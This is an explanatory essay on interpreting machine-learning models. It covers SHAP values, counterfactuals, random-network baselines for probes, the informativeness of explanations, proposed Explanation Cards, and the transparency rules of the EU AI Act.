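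Language models can already give reasons that sound human. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in research on neural networks, cites several studies in which such reasons often failed to match the computation that produced the answer. A reason in plain English is easier to understand than a SHAP value, but understanding it does not help if it is false.

### Judging explanations by decisions

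A different proposal is to ask whether an explanation improves someone's decisions. Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* summarises a 2025 paper on this idea that she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They want researchers who propose a new method to specify a decision it should improve, including the possible actions, the unknown facts that the best action depends on, and a score for each outcome.

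Suppose doctors must decide whether to treat each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and a correct decision scores one point. Some invented results might be:

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Someone who treats nobody | 70 |
| Ideal reasoner who sees only the doctors' own judgments | 76 |
| Doctors with the patients' records and the model's predictions | 77 |
| The same doctors with explanations as well | 79 |
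| Ideal reasoner who sees the patients' records | 85 |

Hullman and colleagues define three values. The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from information about individual patients, here 85 − 70 = 15 points. If it is low, the task is a poor test, because even a perfect explanation could hardly help. The potential complementary value is how much the records could add to what the doctors' judgments already contain, here 85 − 76 = 9 points. The behavioural value is the improvement in an experiment with real people, here 79 − 77 = 2 points.

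Software computes a SHAP value from the patient's record and the model, so the value adds no information about the patient and cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has the record. Explanations of this kind can help only people who reason imperfectly, by making it easier for them to use information they already have. In many experiments, explanations barely improved decisions. These results are easier to judge when compared with how much better an ideal reasoner would have done with the same information, since a gain of two points is disappointing if eight were possible but not if only three were.

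On this view, a statistic can be worth reporting without an interpretation, and it can be useless even if it is well defined. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (2023) gives some reason to separate understanding from usefulness. It compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, such as "because you asked for a high amount", in four experiments with 731 people. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful. Counterfactuals did not make participants better at predicting the AI system's decisions, but they improved participants' own decisions more than causal explanations did.

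Bordt and colleagues are more sceptical of judging statistics by their performance. They consider it absurd to collect some probability distributions and test whether the mean or the median summarises them better according to an outside measure. They are right if nobody has named a purpose, but such a test makes sense if the purpose is to estimate the revenue from an income tax, and the mean would do better. Both groups want researchers to state a question first, though Hullman and colleagues also want proof that the answer helps.

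Readers of Hullman's post raised the harder problem that an explanation can be valuable for reasons the score leaves out. One imagined an AI adviser that correctly predicts a student would regret majoring in physics. If the explanation is that the department treats women badly, she might enrol anyway, out of indignation. Judged by her predicted regret, this would be a worse decision, but she may not agree. Hullman accepts that explanations can matter when researchers have described the decision wrongly, but thinks most work in the field is unclear about its goals even when the decision is simple.

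### Findings from random networks

The third rival view is that describing a model is not enough, because many claims about models are claims about causes. Its supporters begin with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many spots without correcting for the number of tests that some false positives were almost certain.

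*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. The networks have random parameters and have learned nothing, but researchers' methods still return plausible explanations of how they work. Saliency maps are a familiar case. Others involve methods that examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output:

- **A probe** is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.
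- **A sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name the concept it stands for.

Bordt and colleagues extend their argument to probes and autoencoders, since both reduce a complicated network to something simpler. SHAP applies the same formula to every model, whereas researchers who use probes or autoencoders look for a statistic that suits one particular network. Bordt and colleagues still ask what people can learn from that statistic. They think there are already good answers in some cases, such as when a probe predicts an outcome that people understand.

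The dead salmon results are a reason for caution even there. The researchers trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters also did well, and the probes on the real network weren't significantly better at any layer. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "terrible".

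The comparison was less damaging for other properties. The middle layers of BERT were still significantly better than the random copies at identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In another small language model, probes predicted the location of places from their names. They accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before the network had processed the names, and the trained layers improved on this only slightly. The network did learn something about geography, but a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would greatly overestimate how much. For autoencoders, the paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently meaningful features in random language models, so a feature's sensible name does not prove that training produced it.

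The proposed safeguard is a significance test. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, this gives 1/101, or about 0.01. Reading that as a 1% chance that the network has learned nothing relevant would be a mistake. This kind of misreading is the oldest problem in this debate, and researchers who adopt the test face it too.

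### Four ways to go wrong

The paper separates four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together:

1. **Estimation error:** the result depends on accidents such as the choice of data, or the researchers did not correct for many tests.
2. **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
3. **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
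4. **Mismatch between estimand and claim:** the number measures one thing and the claim is about another.

The sentiment probe is an example of a mismatch. Its accuracy measures whether someone can extract a review's sentiment from the activations, but researchers may report it as evidence that the network computes the sentiment itself. This reading is invalid in Bordt and colleagues' sense, even though the statistic isn't vague, since a probe's accuracy is as well defined as a classifier's error rate.

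Non-identifiability is a different problem, because a clearer definition would not solve it. Consider a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals X, and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both measurements are correct, and choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, since A and B are interchangeable.

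The researchers can settle this with another experiment, in which they set the input to 0 and force A to be 1. The output becomes 1, which is impossible if only B matters. Forcing B to be 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, so the correct explanation must include both A and B. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

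The paper replies to Bordt and colleagues on this basis. It accepts their view for questions about what a network does when no one changes it. But the claim that a component carries out a certain step is a claim about what would happen if someone changed that component, so testing the claim requires a causal analysis.

The reply is right about such claims, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The change in output when a researcher forces A to be 1 is a number computed from the network, so it could count as a statistic in the broad sense that Bordt and colleagues use. Counterfactual explanations and interventional SHAP values already describe what happens when someone changes a model's inputs. The causal view adds a reason to choose one statistic over another. To learn how a network works inside, researchers need to measure the effects of changing its parts, which a probe that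 only reads the activations can't do.

Causal claims about a network are also much easier to check than causal claims about the world. A researcher can set a component to any value and rerun the network within seconds. Finding out whether an advanced degree would raise Tom's salary requires a study of people, which no analysis of the model can replace.

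## How can an explanation be issued with a stated meaning?

Choosing the right analysis requires knowing the question first. Bordt and colleagues therefore ask researchers who propose an explanation algorithm to name the specific questions that people can answer with it. Their example is an additive model, which a doctor can read as one curve per feature. The curves show whether the model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, and how a prediction would change if a feature changed. They don't show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once a hospital starts using it.

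For that last question, Bordt and colleagues recommend a measure of fairness. Suppose a bank's model ignores applicants' sex but approves 60% of men and 45% of women because it relies on income. Interventional SHAP gives sex a score of zero for every applicant, while comparing the approval rates shows a 15-percentage-point gap. Explanations may still help a developer later investigate why the gap exists.

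Bordt and colleagues also expect that most explanations will mainly help people trained in data science, because SHAP values and gradients are at least as complex as p-values, which students take courses to understand. But training alone is a weak safeguard, as the statistics teachers who misread p-values show.

### Can a benchmark supply the meaning?

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases on which researchers score competing methods. Bordt and colleagues think that benchmarks can show how explanation algorithms behave, and that shared benchmarks are better than a new measure in every paper. But they doubt that a benchmark can give an explanation an interpretation. They think it would be absurd to rank the mean and the median with a benchmark.

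The five households from earlier, with a mean income of $130,000 and a median of $30,000, show the problem. If the benchmark measures each summary's average distance from the five incomes, the median scores better, at $106,000 against $164,000 for the mean. If it squares each distance before averaging, the mean scores better, because the median's result is 24% higher. More data would not help, because for every dataset the median gives the smallest average distance and the mean gives the smallest average squared distance. The choice of scoring rule therefore determines which summary scores better.

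Benchmarks for explanations have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness, meant to show how well an explanation reflects what the model does, agreed only weakly. An explanation method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. One common measure removes the highest-scoring features and records how quickly the model's output falls. The result depends on what replaces those features, and the fall may come entirely from the model's poor performance on unnatural inputs.

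The argument is less convincing against tests with a known right answer. Bastings and colleagues proposed planting telltale words in a model's training texts, checking that the trained model relies on them, and then testing whether explanation methods rank those words near the top. A method that passes can answer the question of whether a model relies on a telltale word, at least for words like the planted ones. Doctors learn what a biomarker is useful for in much the same way, and in 2024 Bordt and von Luxburg accepted this way of giving an explanation a meaning. A benchmark can therefore help to supply a meaning if someone states the question before choosing the scoring rule.

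### Which models does an explanation rule out?

Even if researchers name a question, the explanation may contain too little information to answer it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proposed a minimum requirement. (The paper's earlier title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, stated the answer.) Their reasoning has four steps:

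1. Before seeing anything, the user has some set of models in mind that the bank or hospital could be using.
2. The prediction for one person rules out every model that would have given that person a different output.
3. The explanation rules out every remaining model that would have produced a different explanation.
4. The explanation is informative if the models left after step 3 form a less complex set than those left after step 2.

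They measure the complexity of a set by how well its models can fit random labels. Draw n people at random and toss a coin for each to get a label σ of +1 or −1. Then find the model f in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the best match over many repetitions:

R = average of [ the largest value, over all f in the set, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

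For example, suppose that models output only +1 or −1, and that we draw two patients, A and B, and label each +1 or −1 by coin toss. If every combination of outputs is possible, some model always matches both labels, so the complexity is 1. Now suppose an explanation shows that the model gives A and B the same output. One of the remaining models still matches both labels when the tosses agree, for a value of 1, but every one of them gets one label right and one wrong when the tosses differ, for a value of 0. The complexity falls to the average of the two values, 0.5, so the explanation is informative.

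Suppose the explanation instead gives the model's output for one invented patient, C. That rules out half of the models, but the remaining models still allow any outputs for A and B, so the complexity stays at 1. An ordinary counterfactual explanation has the same weakness because it covers only one exact combination of features. If the model could be anything, a refused loan applicant learns nothing about how it treats anyone whose features differ even slightly from that combination.

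Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | any function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP values | any decision tree | any tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | any decision tree | any tree of limited depth |
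| Anchor without exceptions | – | any decision tree |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different result | any decision tree or continuous function | any tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: provably the nearest such input | – | any decision tree or continuous function |

For complex models, the explanations that pass describe a whole region of inputs. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest one, then everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same result as she does. Practical software does not guarantee that its counterfactual is the nearest, because it only searches for some nearby input with a different result.

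The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP values depend on the model's outputs across much of the population. For any one patient, however, they depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with that patient. A deep enough tree can isolate these people in tiny regions and give them whatever outputs produce the required SHAP values. The SHAP values therefore don't constrain the tree's outputs for a random sample of other people. The proof assumes continuous features, so it does not directly cover records that include sex, since about half of all patients share the same value.

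SHAP values can be uninformative even for additive models if the term for each feature can be arbitrarily jagged. The score of −0.22 for age shows how the age term at 43 compares with its average, but the term could be very different at 44. So although additivity gives the score a clear meaning, the doctor still needs some guarantee of smoothness before applying it to similar patients.

This requirement is very strict. Suppose an anchor states that the bank's model refuses 99% of applicants who have less than $5,000 and a missed payment. Someone who bets that a randomly chosen applicant of this kind will be refused will win 99% of the time. But the anchor is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, because for any sample of applicants, some tree has its rare exceptions exactly where they are needed to fit the random labels. The anchor therefore seems useful even though it lacks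 the informativeness that Günther and colleagues consider necessary for a useful explanation.

An explanation can be informative but nearly useless. The heart model with 100 trees of depth three is equivalent to a single tree at most 300 questions deep. Its SHAP values are therefore informative to someone who knows this limit, but the set of all trees within the limit is still enormous. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an explanation provides.

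They think developers can make explanations informative either by using simpler models or by adding information about how stable an explanation is for similar people. Without either, they find it "hard to imagine" that current explanations of single predictions are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses.

### Explanation Cards for SHAP values

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed the Explanation Card, a short document that accompanies a single explanation. The software provider runs extra calculations on the model, then states on the card which conclusions the user can and can't draw. The idea comes from model cards and datasheets, which document whole models and datasets.

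One example is a card for the doctor whose patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The card addresses the three conclusions the doctor was tempted to draw: that similar patients have similar SHAP values (stability), that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53 (extrapolation), and that predicted risk generally rises with age (monotonicity).

An explanation is stable only if the model is stable. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth and plotted the SHAP values of one patient's 50 nearest neighbours. Age had a positive value for some neighbours and a negative value for others of nearly the same age. A doctor can see this variation in a plot but not from a single SHAP value.

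Extrapolation and monotonicity can fail even when the plot looks orderly, because the SHAP values of other features may also change with age. In another model trained on the heart data, the SHAP values for age appeared to rise with age, but when the researchers changed one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted score fell as age increased. Among similar patients who had chest pain during exercise, the SHAP value for that pain ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must also depend on something else, possibly age.

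In an additive model, changing age cannot change the SHAP values of the other features, so the doctor can rely on the plot. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive.

Few real models are additive, but a model may be nearly additive for patients like the one in question. To check, one can look at patients of the same age and see how much their SHAP values for age still vary. Let ε be an upper limit on this leftover variance, averaged over the region, for each of the d features. Günther and colleagues prove that some additive model g then approximates the real model f in that region with

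average of (f − g)² ≤ d²ε.

The difference between f and g is a sum of d leftovers, one per feature. Squaring the sum gives d² products, each at most ε on average.

This limit can be loose. Suppose there are 10 features, and SHAP values for patients with the same feature value typically differ from their average by 0.02. Then ε is 0.0004 and the limit is 0.04, which allows a typical error of 0.2, nearly as large as the doctor's −0.22. If these differences were unrelated across features, the typical error would be only about 0.06. Günther and colleagues suggest estimating the error directly by fitting a curve to each feature's SHAP values.

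The card also shows the doctor how far to trust the plot. For each of the 50 neighbours, the provider varies only the age, computes a curve of the predictions, and shifts it to pass through that neighbour's dot in the plot. The card marks the highest and lowest values of these curves at each age with dotted lines and omits the curves themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dotted lines at age 53 are at −0.04 and 0.05. For a 43-year-old neighbour with a SHAP value of −0.22, ten more years would raise the predicted score by 0.18 to 0.27, so the extrapolation is roughly right. If the lines were at −0.60 and 0.50, the change could be anything from −0.38 to +0.72, and the doctor could not conclude that the risk would go up. Günther and colleagues show a card of each kind. They stress that a card is meant to show when a reading fails, since it cannot make every SHAP value meaningful.

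On their sample card, "similar patients" are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325, which is a wide range. A doctor who only wants to know about ageing would also do better with the patient's own curve, which the provider can compute without SHAP. This would follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to use a direct measure where one exists. However, the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed read more into such curves than into SHAP scores.

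### A card for a refused loan

A card for a counterfactual explanation is easier to write. Günther and colleagues made one for a model trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The software refuses an applicant with no savings and advises her to save 100 DM. According to the card, the advice remains valid if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans would not affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. The loan applicant described earlier had to guess at such conditions when she planned her next two years.

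The conditions can also reveal strange behaviour in a model. A second card, for predicted income, advises someone to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, so a doctorate might undo the favourable prediction.

The conditions on each card are easy to find because the model behind it is a single decision tree. Each question on the path to an approval sets a limit on one feature, and together these limits describe a region in which the model approves everyone. A provider that uses a random forest or a neural network would need another way to find such a region, and the region might be too small to help anyone. The loan card also has the same problem as the bank's explanation in the earlier example, because it still gives the lack of savings as the reason for the refusal.

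### Will users read the cards correctly?

Günther and colleagues leave tests with users to future work, and nobody seems to have published one in the two months since, so the best available evidence comes from related studies. Günther and colleagues cite VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), who found that lay users understood counterfactuals describing a region more easily than those describing a single point. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested also helped people recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. Both results are encouraging, but a SHAP card with a plot and dotted lines for every feature takes much more effort to read. Günther and colleagues describe its content as more technical and hope for simpler versions.

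*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, cautions that an analyst and the person who receives the explanation may interpret the evidence with different background beliefs. People can also interpret the sentences on a card differently. According to the sample SHAP card, the plot and its fitted line "roughly reflect" how age affects the prediction, but two doctors could disagree about how rough that is.

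Users also have to trust whoever writes the card. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) finds that it is hard for an outside auditor, or a group of users who pool the explanations they received, to detect misleading ones by checking them for consistency. The region on a loan card is easier to check if the auditor can run the model. Suppose the auditor enters 300 randomly chosen applicants from the region and the model approves them all. If the model refused more than 1% of such applicants, the chance of this result would be less than 5%.

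### Checklists for researchers

Other proposals ask researchers to report how they obtained an explanation. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. The items include which output is explained, what counts as a feature, the reference population, how the method treats unknown features, and which known weaknesses apply. Their example, a full report on a credit-risk model, takes one paragraph. It mentions 14 features, 1,000 reference records, the interventional version of SHAP, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, which affects how SHAP scores the two features.

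The checklist would have supplied the reference population missing from the doctor's screen. But someone who knows exactly how the software calculated −0.22 may still not know whether the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. The checklist is more useful to other researchers, who need these details to repeat or compare results.

For claims about the inside of a neural network, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends stating the estimand, the interventions the claim covers, and the alternative explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In the earlier example of a network with two parts that both copy the input, a researcher who had only switched off part B would have to report both that only A may matter and that either part may be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should report how closely even the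 best explanation fits the network, and whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about the network's mechanism.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), a position paper, asks researchers to define the concrete problem each new method addresses and criticises methods with adjustable settings whose meaning is unspecified. In its survey of researchers and practitioners, 44.1% reported difficulty understanding explanations or conveying them to end users, 26.5% did not know how to choose a method's settings, and 23.5% did not know which method to choose. All three percentages would fit a sample of 34 people, so they may be imprecise.

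### What the EU AI Act asks for

These proposals are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will require some providers to help users interpret their systems. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as the doctor. Where applicable, the provider's instructions must include the information deployers need to interpret and use the output in this way.

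Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not provide this right. The EU's data protection law, for example, already requires some explanation of fully automated decisions.

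*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, so the December 2027 date would apply to the bank's loan software.

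Günther and colleagues argue that Explanation Cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and help deployers prepare the explanations that Article 86 requires. They are assessing their own proposal, and neither article mentions such cards. European standards bodies are still writing the detailed standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU has published the references to these standards, a provider who follows them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Providers would have a much stronger reason to issue cards if the standards required something similar.
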